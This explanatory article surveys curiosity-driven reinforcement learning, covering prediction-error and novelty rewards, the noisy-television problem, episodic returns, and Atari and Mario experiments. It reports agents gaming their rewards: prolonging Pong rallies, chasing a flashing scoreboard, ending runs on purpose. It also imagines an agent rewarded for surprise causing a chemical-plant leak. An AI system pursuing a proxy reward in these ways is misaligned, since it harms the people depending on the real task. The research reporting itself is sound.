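# How agents driven only by novelty and prediction error behave

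## How an agent can be rewarded for surprise alone

In curiosity-driven learning, a branch of machine learning, a program computes its own reward, either from its failures to predict what happens next or from the unfamiliarity of what it observes. Researchers usually add this reward to an ordinary task reward so that the program explores more widely while learning the task. In some experiments, they have removed the task reward and rewarded the program only for surprise. Its behavior then depends on how it computes surprise and on whether future rewards stop counting when a run ends.

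In reinforcement learning, an agent (the learning program) learns by trial and error. It receives an observation from its environment, such as a frame of a video game, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new observation and usually a number, the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2024), in the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a discount factor of 0.99, which multiplies a reward's value by 0.99 for each step of delay, so a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away is worth 0.86 now. At 0.99 the agent in effect looks about 100 steps ahead, and at 0.999 about 1,000. Many environments are divided into episodes, each running from a starting state to a final one such as "game over", after which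 a reset returns the agent to the start.

An agent's reward normally comes from its environment or designer, as a game score does. This extrinsic reward teaches little when it is rare, because an agent that has never received any has nothing to learn from. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) gives the example of a baby of eight or nine months who sees a box of sweets on top of some kitchen furniture. The baby can get closer by crawling to the furniture and stretching out an arm, but still can't reach the box. A baby who forgets the sweets and plays may learn over the next months to stand, push chairs around and climb on them, and can then reach the box. Intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself, is a way to encourage that kind of play.

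According to Oudeyer, exploration bonuses go back at least to 1978. The idea of rewarding an agent for its own prediction errors comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). His *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) restates the mechanism. One module, the world model, learns to predict the next input. Another, the controller, chooses actions and receives reward whenever the prediction is wrong. The controller therefore learns to bring about situations that the model predicts badly. As the model learns from those situations, its predictions improve and the reward disappears. The controller then gets "bored", as Schmidhuber put it, and turns to parts of the environment that are still unpredictable.

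Schmidhuber recognized early that prediction errors never go away where the environment is random, so he proposed rewarding learning progress, the improvement of predictions, instead of error. In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, Schmidhuber (2005) dated the error-based principle to a 1990 report and the improvement-based one to 1991. He also wrote the total reward as a combination of an external and an internal part, and paid special attention to the case in which the external part is always zero, so that the agent is driven by curiosity only.

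### The reward formula

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, give the reward in its modern form. The agent observes x, takes action a, and then observes x′. A function φ compresses each observation into a shorter list of numbers, its features, and the space of those lists is the feature space. A forward model reads x and a and assigns a probability p to each possible set of next features. The reward is

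r = −log p(φ(x′) | x, a)

This quantity is the surprisal: the less probable the model had rated what in fact happened, the larger the reward. In their experiments Burda and colleagues used a simpler version, in which the forward model f makes one best guess and the reward is the squared distance between that guess and the outcome:

r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

If p is a bell curve of fixed width centred on the guess, then −log p equals the squared distance multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, so the two formulas rank transitions in the same order.

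The choice of φ matters because a forward model that predicts raw pixels can make large errors on unimportant details. Burda and colleagues wanted features that are compact, contain everything relevant, and stay stable while the agent learns. No method they considered guaranteed all three. Raw pixels keep everything and are hard to predict. Features from a network with random, frozen weights never change, but they may leave out something relevant. Learned features can be better chosen, though they change during training.

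### One round of training

Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the training procedure out as a loop. Their agents received a task reward as well; for a curiosity-only agent the loop is the same with the task reward set to zero. Each round goes as follows:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program stores every transition (observation, action, next observation).
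2. The forward model, as it stands, scores the new transitions, and the surprisal of each becomes its reward.
3. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that well-paid actions become more likely.
4. The forward model trains on the stored transitions, which lowers its error on them.

The model scores each transition before training on it, so the agent is rewarded for what the model has not yet learned. Suppose the agent opens a door for the first time, and the model had assigned the view behind it a probability of 1 percent. The reward is 4.6 (using natural logarithms). Some visits later, the model assigns the same view 90 percent, and the reward is down to 0.11. At 99 percent it is 0.01. Meanwhile, step 3 has made the policy more likely to open the door, even though most of the reward for opening it is gone. Achiam and Sastry rely on the model being accurate only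 around transitions that the agent has already made, which makes surprise higher in unfamiliar places.

An intrinsic reward fades as the agent repeats a feat, while a game score for that feat stays the same. Burda and colleagues write that "what is new and novel becomes old and boring with time". Schmidhuber's later survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2019), describes the arrangement as a contest between two networks, in which the controller maximises the error that the world model minimises. Such an agent has no final policy to settle on as long as the model keeps learning. In principle, the reward for visiting a place can rise again if the agent has left it and the model's training data no longer include it.

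How far the reward falls depends on the environment. Write p* for the true probabilities. The average surprisal of an action then splits into two parts:

average r = H(p*) + D(p* ‖ p)

The term D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from the truth, and it goes to zero as the model learns. The term H, the entropy of the outcome, is the uncertainty that learning cannot reduce. For a fair coin H is 0.69, so an agent with a perfect model of the coin still receives an average reward of 0.69 per toss indefinitely. This causes the noisy-television problem, named after a thought experiment about an agent in front of a screen of static.

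Achiam and Sastry knew that their surprisal reward could lead an agent to seek noise, but argued that this defect might do no harm. They reasoned that intrinsic reward is mostly useful early on, and that an agent that finds the task reward before its model is fully trained should never start seeking noise. This is a fair defence of surprisal as an aid to a task, but it doesn't apply to a curiosity-only agent, which has no task reward to find.

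### Two widely used methods

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) introduces the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which rewards an agent for errors in predicting learned features of its observations. The features are meant to exclude things like leaves moving in a breeze, which are very hard to predict and don't affect the agent. ICM learns them by training a network to predict which action the agent took between two successive observations, given the features of both. Training keeps information that helps with this prediction, so the features tend to include the agent's own movements and omit the leaves. A forward model then predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and the reward is its squared error times a scaling constant.

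This filter may remove too much or too little. Pathak and colleagues also wanted the features to cover things that the agent cannot control but that can affect it, such as a vehicle driven by someone else, but the guessing exercise gives no obvious reason to keep the vehicle. Burda and colleagues name this as a possible weakness of the method. The filter can also let through randomness that the agent's own actions set off, as it does with a television that the agent can switch.

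*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a method, RND, that uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, so it always outputs the same list of numbers for a given image, though the numbers have no particular meaning. The predictor network trains on the agent's observations to reproduce the target's output, and the reward is the squared error between the two outputs. The calculation uses neither a forward model nor the agent's action. RND therefore rewards unfamiliar observations, whereas ICM rewards transitions that differ from its forecast.

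RND would stop rewarding novelty if the predictor learned to copy the target on every possible image. To test whether this happens, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mixing zeros with one other digit in varying proportions. The predictor's error on new images of the other digit was larger when it had trained on fewer examples of that digit, so ordinary training did not produce a perfect copy, at least on this small problem.

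### Why a prediction can fail

The RND paper by Burda and colleagues lists four reasons for a large prediction error, and novelty is only one of them. The everyday examples here are not from the paper.

- The predictor has met too few similar cases. A newcomer to a city cannot say where the bus will turn off the main road, and a month later the newcomer can.
- The outcome is random. Someone who has watched ten thousand tosses of a fair coin does no better on the next one.
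- The predictor lacks information, or is too simple for the job. A card player cannot tell what an opponent holds, although nothing about a hand already dealt is random any more. Someone who assumes that the days lengthen by the same amount every week will be wrong for most of the year, however long they keep records.
- Training has failed to find the best predictor available. A commuter who keeps nudging a first guess about the trains may settle on "every twelve minutes" and never arrive at the true pattern, every ten minutes before nine o'clock and every fifteen after, though it is simple enough to learn.

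Of the causes of prediction error, only a lack of similar past experience indicates novelty. It is also the only cause that reliably fades as the agent gains experience of a place, which is why prediction error can work as a reward for exploring. But the reward is a single number, so a place the agent has never visited can earn it exactly the same reward as a place too complicated for its model.

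According to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a reward that combines reducible and irreducible uncertainty need not shrink as an agent becomes familiar with noisy surroundings, so the agent may keep exploring what its model already captures as well as it can. Burda and colleagues noted in their large-scale study that a poor learning algorithm, a weak model or a partial view of the environment "can lead to exactly the same problem", even without true randomness. An observer therefore can't tell which of these causes is at work just from seeing an agent linger somewhere.

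RND was designed with these causes of error in mind. Its target network is deterministic, and its designers can choose a target that the predictor is capable of matching. This rules out randomness and a too-simple model as causes of error, but imperfect training can still cause it.

### What happens to the return when a run ends

Learning algorithms usually receive a "done" flag that marks the last step of an episode. They use it to compute the episodic return, which counts future reward only up to that step. Without the flag, an algorithm computes the non-episodic return, which also counts reward from later episodes. It then treats the reset as an ordinary step, with the opening screen of the next episode as the next observation.

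Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per step in unexplored areas and 0.1 per step in the familiar opening of a game, which takes 100 steps to cross. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that can stay in unexplored areas indefinitely has a return of 100. After a game over, the return is 0 under the episodic count and about 43 under the non-episodic count. Roughly 6 of that 43 comes from the opening and 37 from the unexplored areas beyond it, discounted for the delay. A game over lowers the agent's return under both counts, but under the non-episodic count this is only because the agent spends time crossing familiar areas again.

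Burda and colleagues make the same point with Alice, a player who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If rewards after a game over didn't count, she might be too cautious to try. Her actual loss from a game over is having to play through the beginning again.

Burda and colleagues give a second reason to remove the flag in the large-scale study: it can leak information about the task, which limits what an experiment can show about curiosity. In Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score without any curiosity. A negative reward per step teaches the agent to end the run as fast as it can.

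Squared prediction error is never negative, so when returns are counted per episode, it partly rewards the agent for staying alive. Achiam and Sastry's surprisal bonus could be negative, so in environments where the agent can die, they shifted all bonuses upward to keep the average from penalizing survival. A report that a curious agent avoids death is hard to interpret without knowing whether its algorithm received the end-of-episode signal.

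If the task reward is also non-episodic, an agent could collect a reward near the start of a game, end the game on purpose, and repeat this endlessly. When Burda and colleagues combined the two kinds of reward, they therefore kept the task reward episodic and the intrinsic reward non-episodic, estimated the two returns separately, and added them.

### Measuring success without a task

A curiosity-only agent has no task, so its training provides no measure of success. Its reward can't serve as one because it falls as the forward model improves, and a high value may come from either new territory or a random event such as a coin toss. Researchers instead use measures that aren't part of the training. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues recorded the game score, which the agent never received. They called it "just a proxy" because a game may give points for things unrelated to exploring.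 For RND, Burda and colleagues also counted how many rooms an agent found in the platform game Montezuma's Revenge.

The number of rooms an agent visits is closer than its score to what people ordinarily mean by exploration. But the two are hard to separate in that game, because picking up a key earns points and the key opens a door to more rooms. The score rises because the agent's search for surprise leads it through events that earn points, so a rising score is not evidence that the agent is trying to score.

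Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, tested how closely game score is related to exploration. They collected more than 2 billion steps of play from 26 agent-game pairings across three Atari games and Minecraft. The Atari agents included ICM and RND, each trained once on intrinsic reward alone and once with the task reward added. They then calculated three measures that don't use the score: how widely the agent's observations were spread, how much could be learned about the game's rules from the play, and how strongly the agent's actions determined what it observed next. These measures had correlations of 0.54, 0.49 and 0.41 with game score, and 0.89, 0.79 and 0.66 with similarity to human play.

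The figures for human similarity may partly reflect how similarity was measured. Matusch and colleagues defined it as the overlap between the distinct screen images that people and agents had reached, after shrinking each image to a coarse 8 by 8 grid. An agent that reaches more distinct images will tend to share more of them with human players. The figures for score do not have this problem, but they are modest. Even at the highest figure, 0.54, differences in score account for less than a third of the variation in how widely the agents' observations ranged.

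## Atari games and Super Mario played without a score

Burda and colleagues ran the first large study of agents with no reward except curiosity. It covers 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, a juggling task, a version of Pong in which one agent controls both paddles, and two three-dimensional mazes, one with a television in it. The maze results come from agents that also earned a reward for reaching a goal. In the other environments, the agents trained without a score or an end-of-episode signal.

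The agents learned from images, which the program shrank to 84 by 84 grey pixels. It supplied the last four observations together because a single image doesn't show which way a ball is moving. Typically, 128 copies of a game ran in parallel and trained one shared policy, but the mazes and the two physics simulations used only 32 copies. Most of the published curves average three training runs with different random seeds, which is a small sample for judging any single game.

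Burda and colleagues first compared four feature spaces on eight Atari games and Mario. Forward models that predicted raw pixels did badly in every game. A variational autoencoder, which learns features by compressing and rebuilding images, worked fairly well but was somewhat unstable. For the full set of Atari games, they kept the other two: inverse-dynamics features, which ICM learns by predicting the agent's action, and the output of a frozen random network.

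### Better than random, but by how much?

With inverse-dynamics features, the curious agent outscored an agent pressing buttons at random in 75 percent of the Atari games, and with random features it did so in 70 percent. The caption to the plots of all 48 games gives slightly lower figures, 71 and 67 percent, for "the majority of the training process". The effect is real either way, because if curiosity made no difference to the score, the curious agent would come out ahead in only about half the games, and 36 wins out of 48 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Learning the features made little difference on Atari, where inverse-dynamics features beat random ones in 55 percent of the games.

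However, a count of wins over random play does not measure how well the agents played. Matusch and colleagues trained their own curiosity-only agents and published each agent's average reward per step. In the submarine game Seaquest, their ICM agent beat random play by about 16 percent, which would count as a win in a tally like the one above, but an agent trained on the score earned more than four times as much as the ICM agent.

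Results are similar in Crafter, a survival game like a simplified Minecraft, which human players also played for comparison. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) lists 22 achievements in the game, from collecting wood to mining a diamond, and combines an agent's success rates into one score that gives extra weight to the rare achievements. Each agent played for a million steps.

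| Environment and measure | Random play | Curiosity only | Trained on the task reward | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, reward per step | 0.155 | 0.179 (ICM), 0.142 (RND) | 0.764 | no figure |
| Breakout, reward per step | 0.007 | 0.070 (ICM), 0.079 (RND) | 0.058 | no figure |
| Crafter, achievement score | 1.6% | 2.1% (Plan2Explore), 2.0% (RND) | 4.3% to 10.0% | 50.5% |

Both curiosity-only agents in Crafter beat random play, and the better one closed about one percent of the gap between random play and human experts. A million steps is a short training run, so longer training might narrow the gap. In Breakout, a curious agent outscored one trained on points. Beating random play could therefore mean either a tiny improvement or a better score than an agent trained on points, because random button presses rarely complete anything that takes several correct actions in a row.

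In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues note that in some environments the agent's behavior "seems to minimize the return". They suggest that the score may have little to do with what the agent explores, or that the agent may explore badly.

Later evidence suggests that the older method scored poorly on Atlantis because it explored badly. In *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning*, Santana, Costa and Colombini (2025) reran that method and got an average of 9,800 points, about what random play earns. They then trained an agent, also without the score, using a different forward model built from small modules that compete to describe the scene. It averaged 47,540. They ended each episode at death, which can make survival itself rewarding, but they did so in all their experiments,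 so this can't easily account for the gap. The new agent scored higher in 16 of the 18 games they tried. They also found that with the older method's original way of normalizing images, the policy typically collapsed after 50 million steps.

The agent's trouble in Ice Hockey may arise because conceding a goal changes the screen about as much as scoring one, and prediction error doesn't depend on which side scored. This could also explain why the agent in ordinary Pong tried to prolong the game instead of winning it.

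### Mario, the ant and the juggler

The study's best-known result comes from Super Mario Bros., in which the player runs and jumps through a series of levels. Burda and colleagues used a faster simulator than in earlier work and trained for about 100 times as long. With 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel instead of 128, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Each update to its networks used 16 times as much play as with 128 copies, and they say they make no claim about how efficiently the agent used that experience. They conclude that curiosity-only agents should improve as the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm does.

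Another experiment tested whether what an agent learned in one level helped in another. The agents trained on Level 1-1 by curiosity alone, then continued on Level 1-2 or Level 1-3, again without a score. On Level 1-2, which has the same daytime colors, the earlier training helped agents with either random or inverse-dynamics features. On Level 1-3, which takes place at night, it helped only the agents with inverse-dynamics features, and less than on Level 1-2.

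The juggling task had one paddle and two balls. The agent learned to intercept and strike balls that came within reach, which Burda and colleagues measured by counting bounces.

Burda and colleagues had no such measure for the ant. The environment normally rewards distance along a track, but a curious agent may head in any direction, so they referred readers to a video in which "a walking like behavior emerges", a judgment based on how the movement looks. *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions* (2022) reports that two other curiosity methods, RND and one that rewards disagreement among several forward models, found no interesting behavior in Ant, a robot of the same kind. Burda and colleagues used a different method, so this isn't a failed replication, but it does suggest that curiosity doesn't automatically produce a walking gait. They released videos of all 54 environments,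 so readers can judge the gait for themselves.

### Strikes for the sake of a flashing scoreboard

In Bowling, the curious agent played better than agents trained on the game's own points. OpenAI, where Burda and Edwards worked, wrote in a blog post on curiosity and RND that the agent was probably attracted to "the difficult-to-predict flashing of the scoreboard" that follows a strike. To see the flashing, the agent had to knock down all the pins with one ball, which is also what a good bowler tries to do. On this explanation, the agent would have learned to miss if the scoreboard had flashed after a miss instead.

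The explanation, which the post introduces with "We think", is still a guess. If it is right, an agent retrained with the scoreboard covered should get fewer strikes.

The agents that the curious agent beat in Bowling were also handicapped by their training reward. Researchers commonly clip Atari rewards to the range from −1 to 1, so that the same training settings work for games with very different scores. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that an agent trained this way cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. According to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), ten strikes in a row in Bowling lead to one reward of 300, which clipping turns into 1, so an agent does better by knocking the pins down one at a time and learns to avoid strikes. *FRESH* (2020) explains that the points for a strike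 also arrive only at the end of the next turn. The curious agent therefore outscored rivals whose training reward discouraged the best play, and it did so because an attraction unrelated to the score happened to lead it to knock down pins.

Bowling also shows that "without a score" is not quite accurate. The agents never received points as a reward, but many Atari games print the score on the screen, where the agents can see it. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that a change in the displayed score rewards the agent if the change is hard to predict. Networks easily learn to use such cues. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a network trained to predict the reward in Seaquest from images, which could do so by checking whether the score pixels changed, without reading the digits. The paper recommends removing the display when testing methods that learn rewards, and the same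 precaution would make sense when testing curiosity. The display probably matters less in most games than in Bowling, since the digits cover little of the screen and a counter that rises in regular steps soon becomes predictable.

### Do game designers put novelty where the points are?

Burda and colleagues attribute the general pattern to how people design games. They write that designers "are very good at setting up curriculums" that lead a player through the task. Players see a new level with new enemies when they succeed and the opening again when they fail. An agent rewarded for unfamiliar sights is therefore rewarded for success, even though it has no information about what counts as success.

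If this is right, agents driven by curiosity should score well in games where they must succeed to see anything new, and poorly in games where they can find plenty of variety without succeeding.

Mario fits the first half of the prediction. OpenAI's post describes the intrinsic reward there as "particularly well-aligned" with the goal of advancing, because the agent cannot predict the details of an area it has just found. Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) used Mario as a test in *RLeXplore*, a software library for comparing intrinsic rewards, because exploring the game goes together with doing well in it. After 10 million steps without task rewards, their ICM agents succeeded in 30 percent of episodes, and agents using RIDE, a method that rewards actions for changing the observation's features, succeeded in 50 percent. Even in Mario, however, their RND agent scored zero unless they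 normalized its observations in a particular way.

Mario's first level may also be an easy test. *RIDE* (2020) reports that every method tried there, including one with no intrinsic reward, learned a similarly good policy from the score within a million frames.

In the Seaquest experiments of Matusch and colleagues, both curiosity-only agents saw a far wider range of screens than the random agent or the agent trained on points, but their scores stayed close to the random agent's. People designed Seaquest too, so human design alone doesn't make novelty and score agree. Matusch and colleagues also measured how closely their three score-free measures tracked the score within each game. The correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.91 in Breakout, from 0.22 to 0.61 in Seaquest, and from 0.00 to 0.19 in Montezuma's Revenge. Each correlation is based on only seven agents, and they present the figures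 as exploratory. They suspect that judging a curious agent by its score works in "linear environments such as Mario" but may fail where a player could pursue many different tasks.

Crafter is such a place. Hafner designed it with many independent achievements and no single path through them. He also made survival difficult, because players in earlier environments could often stay alive by doing nothing, which allows degenerate ways of maximizing an intrinsic reward. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), adults and children played Crafter for up to 20 minutes without being told the aim or shown a score. On average, the adults beat the curiosity-driven agents on all five measures of exploration, which included the share of the map visited and the number of achievements unlocked. Agents trained on a reward tailored to the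 game also beat the curiosity-driven agents on most of these measures.

Crafter's design therefore guides players who have no score. But an adult who sees a tree and a table already has some idea what wood is for, and Lidayan and colleagues name such prior knowledge as one possible reason people explore better than agents. To an agent that starts from pixels, a new patch of forest may be as surprising as a new tool. The designers' curriculum guides such an agent only if its measure of novelty gives the highest reward to the next step in the game.

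In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained agents on Game Boy games such as Pokémon Red and Link's Awakening, which they write "cannot be cleared with curiosity alone". They rewarded agents for reaching screens unlike any they had seen earlier in the same episode. The agents often learned a single route to one highly rewarded event, such as entering a new map. Because the record of past screens reset with every episode, the same event earned the same reward each time. Ashok and colleagues got more variety by training later agents with the earlier agents' screens already in the record, so that repeating earlier discoveries no longer earned a reward.

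The design argument holds in a narrower form. Novelty and score rise together in games where the player must succeed to see new material and the agent's features register that material. Burda and colleagues didn't separate this from other possible reasons for a rising score, including the score displayed on the screen and the tendency of longer games to earn more points. A direct test would change a game so that failure opened new areas instead of success, and see whether the curious agent learned to fail.

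Atari games also suit curiosity-driven agents because they contain little randomness. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* notes that the console is deterministic by design. Burda and colleagues saw no agent fixate on noise in their games, and had to add a television to a maze to show this happening.

Outside games, both advantages may be missing. A chemical plant isn't designed so that its most useful states are its most surprising ones. When the plant runs well, its instruments show nearly the same readings as the day before, while a leak produces readings that no one has seen. An agent rewarded only for surprise would have a reason to cause the leak, and would be rewarded as much for it as for discovering a new level in a game.

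## Why curious agents avoid losing a life

In the Atari game Breakout, the player has five lives and loses one whenever the ball slips past the paddle. Knocked-out bricks stay out until the last life is gone, when the game restarts with a full wall. The curiosity-only agents in the large-scale study by Burda and colleagues learned to keep the ball in play, although they received no points and no signal that a game had ended.

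The result in Pong was similar. In the two-player version, one network controlled both paddles, choosing a combination of moves for the left and right paddles. A point for one paddle was a point against the other, so the score couldn't show how well the agent played, and Burda and colleagues recorded the length of the games instead. The rallies grew longer during training until they broke the emulator, the program that imitates the Atari console. After a certain number of steps, the background began to cycle through random colors and the paddles stopped responding, which ruined the policy. Game length jumps at that point on the curve, and only the part before the jump is evidence of how well the agent kept the ball in play.

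In ordinary Pong, against the game's built-in opponent, the games also grew longer while the score levelled off. Burda and colleagues concluded that the agent was maximizing bounces of the ball instead of points, and OpenAI wrote in its blog post that the agent "tried to prolong the game rather than win". The researchers measured game length and score, but they inferred what the agent was trying to do.

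Burda and colleagues write that death, for an agent with no end-of-episode signal, is a transition like any other, "to be avoided only if it is boring". A reset is boring because it returns the agent to scenes it already predicts well. In Breakout, each brick that disappears makes the remaining pattern less familiar, and OpenAI reports spikes in the intrinsic reward when the agent saw new patterns early in training. Losing the last life replaces the less familiar pattern with the full wall, which the agent has seen most often.

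If this is right, the agent should sometimes avoid winning too. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (Hwang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) notes that the same wall comes back when the player has cleared every brick. OpenAI mentions a spike of reward the first time its agent cleared the wall. After the agent has cleared it many times, the spike should fade, and the agent should become reluctant to hit the last few bricks. Burda and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

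Boredom explains the agent's behavior less well in Pong than in Breakout. Hwang and colleagues point out that only the paddles and the ball move in Pong, over a plain background. The start of a new game looks much like the middle of an old one, so a reset doesn't take the agent far from anything new. The agent may keep the ball in play simply because a ball in flight between two moving paddles is harder to predict than the pause after a point.

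### What a reset costs

In the earlier example of a game with a familiar opening, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step at the frontier of what it has explored and 0.1 per step in the opening. After dying, it needs 100 steps to get back to the frontier. With a discount factor of 0.99, and if these rewards stay fixed, death reduces the agent's return from 100 to about 43, a loss of about 57. If returns stop at death, the agent loses all 100.

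With f for the reward per step at the frontier, s for the reward per step in the opening, L for the length of the way back and γ for the discount factor, the cost of death when returns run through the reset is

cost = (f − s) × (1 − γ^L) / (1 − γ)

The fraction is the discounted length of the way back, here about 63 steps. On each of those steps, the agent receives 0.9 less reward than it would have at the frontier. The table shows the effect of changing one number in the example at a time.

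| Change to the example | Value of staying alive | Cost of death if returns run through the reset | Cost of death if returns stop at death |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 57 | 100 |
| Frontier pays 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Frontier pays 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Opening pays 0.5 | 100 | 32 | 100 |
| Way back takes 13 steps | 100 | 11 | 100 |
| Discount factor is 0.999 | 1,000 | 86 | 1,000 |

Once the furthest part of the game the agent has reached is as dull to it as the opening, the agent loses nothing by dying, as long as its return includes rewards from after the reset. If that part becomes duller than the opening, the agent gains by dying. The example depends on the agent playing again after it dies, which it could not do after a permanent shutdown.

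An experiment by Pathak and colleagues with their ICM agent may show what happens when a curious agent can no longer reach anything new. They trained the agent by curiosity alone on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and then ran it on the third level, where it covered an average distance of 319. When they continued training it on the third level, again by curiosity alone, the average fell to 98. The agent could not get past a hard point in the level and could already predict everything before that point, so it received almost no reward and its policy gradually got worse. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom. The result is consistent with the agent losing almost no reward by dying when nothing new is within reach, but a policy that trains on almost no reward may also deteriorate for reasons unrelated to dying.

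### Any positive reward can teach survival

An agent can also learn to survive when the opening is no less rewarding than the rest of the game. Squared prediction error is never negative, so it rewards staying alive whenever returns stop at death. In the table's third row, every part of the game gives the same low reward, but an agent that dies still loses all its future reward if returns stop at death.

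Adding the same constant c to the reward for every step separates the two causes. If returns continue through resets, every policy's return rises by c / (1 − γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same and the agent has no reason to behave differently. If returns stop at death, the return of a policy that survives for n steps changes by c × (1 − γ^n) / (1 − γ), an amount whose size grows with n. A positive constant then makes the agent more careful and a negative one makes it more reckless, even though the constant has nothing to do with curiosity.

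*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of a reward that was always negative. The agents, which were not curious, walked along a simulated sidewalk where certain states ended the run without any penalty. One of the methods tested, taken from earlier work, gives the agent a negative reward for views that resemble a stored image of danger. This should have kept the agent away from danger, but the reward was at least slightly negative for every view, so each step alive added a penalty. Runs with this reward lasted 61 steps on average, against 115 for an ordinary agent without it. Sanchez and colleagues explain that the constant penalty made it optimal to end the run.

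An apparent mirror image of the boredom result has the same problem. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents for seeing familiar things. In the shooting game Doom, these agents learned to end their runs as soon as possible, and the researchers had to make them invulnerable during training. In Tetris, they had to keep the run going after a game over, because an agent could otherwise end it early by stacking its pieces in a single tower. They attribute the early endings in Doom to the agent's return to a similar starting state. If they are right, these agents were attracted by the same familiar start that curious agents avoid. But the reward in Tetris is the logarithm of a probability, which is never above zero, so an agent there could improve its return just by ending the run, even if it had no use for a familiar start.

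To test whether agents avoid dying only because survival is rewarded, Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal in their large-scale study. Without it, an agent that stays alive in a dull place gets no more reward than one that dies and restarts somewhere equally dull. The agents still avoided dying. This is evidence that the reward for surviving isn't the only cause, and it supports the boredom explanation better than any of the videos do.

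### The Mario agent of 2017

Burda and colleagues add that earlier work on agents without task rewards had neglected the problem. The criticism applies to some of their own work, since Pathak and two of his 2017 coauthors also took part in the 2018 study.

In the 2017 experiments, the ICM agent learned to get through more than 30 percent of Mario's first level with no reward from the game. It also learned to kill or dodge enemies, which Pathak and colleagues illustrate with a video. They suggest it may have learned this because an agent that is killed early sees only a small part of the game, which saturates its curiosity, and it has to get past enemies to reach new parts.

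The 2017 paper does not mention removing the end-of-episode signal. If the learning algorithm received the signal in the usual way, the agent had two reasons to avoid enemies, since surviving let it reach new scenery and also earned it reward for every extra step, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

The Mario experiment also measured distance, not deaths. On the first level, the agent covered a distance of more than 200 in only half of the test runs, and more than 600 in about 36 percent. These figures don't show how many of the shorter runs ended because an enemy killed Mario and how many ended because he got stuck against a pipe.

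The 2018 Mario agent discovered 11 levels without an end-of-episode signal, so a curious agent can learn to survive in Mario without a reward for surviving. But it also trained for much longer than the 2017 agent and used a different learning algorithm, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of the 2017 agent's caution came from the signal.

Mistakes in handling the signal are also easy to overlook. OpenAI describes a bug in its RND code that accidentally filled an array with zeros, so the returns for the game score continued through resets when they should have stopped. The team noticed only because the agent's estimates of its future score rose and fell with suspicious regularity.

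### The missing test

In their 2018 study, Burda and colleagues observed the agents, plotted their scores and game lengths, and offered the boredom explanation, which fits what they saw. They did not test it by changing what happens after a death.

A direct test would keep the end-of-episode signal off and vary where agents restart after dying. Some would return to the usual opening, some would continue from the spot where they died, and some would restart in a part of the game they had never seen. All of them would see the same death animation, and the researchers would count deaths per thousand steps. If agents avoid dying because it returns them to a familiar opening, those that restart there should die least often. Agents that continue from the same spot should do little to avoid dying, and agents that restart somewhere new should learn to die on purpose.

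If all the groups avoided death equally, something else would have to be the cause. The agents might survive as a side effect of doing something surprising. In Breakout, hitting the ball soon changes the pattern of bricks, so an agent that looks only a few seconds ahead would learn to hit the ball for that reason alone. It would stay alive even though its estimates of future reward never took the full wall into account.

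In Breakout, losing a ball resets the wall only on the last life, and the screen shows how many lives remain. An agent that avoids the familiar wall should therefore play most carefully on its last life, while an agent that only seeks the next change in the bricks should play the same way throughout. Burda and colleagues could have tested this with the runs they already had by comparing how often the agent missed the ball with each number of lives remaining.

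### Episodic agents in Montezuma's Revenge

The RND paper by Burda and colleagues comes closest to a controlled comparison. They trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge without using the score as a reward, and varied whether intrinsic returns stopped at a game over or continued past it. Agents whose returns continued (the non-episodic setting) found more rooms and scored higher. The best setting used a discount factor of 0.999. One of its runs found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and four of its five runs reached a best score of 6,700.

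Burda and colleagues had expected this because they had argued that episodic returns would make a player like Alice too cautious. In Montezuma's Revenge, most new rooms lie beyond dangerous moves.

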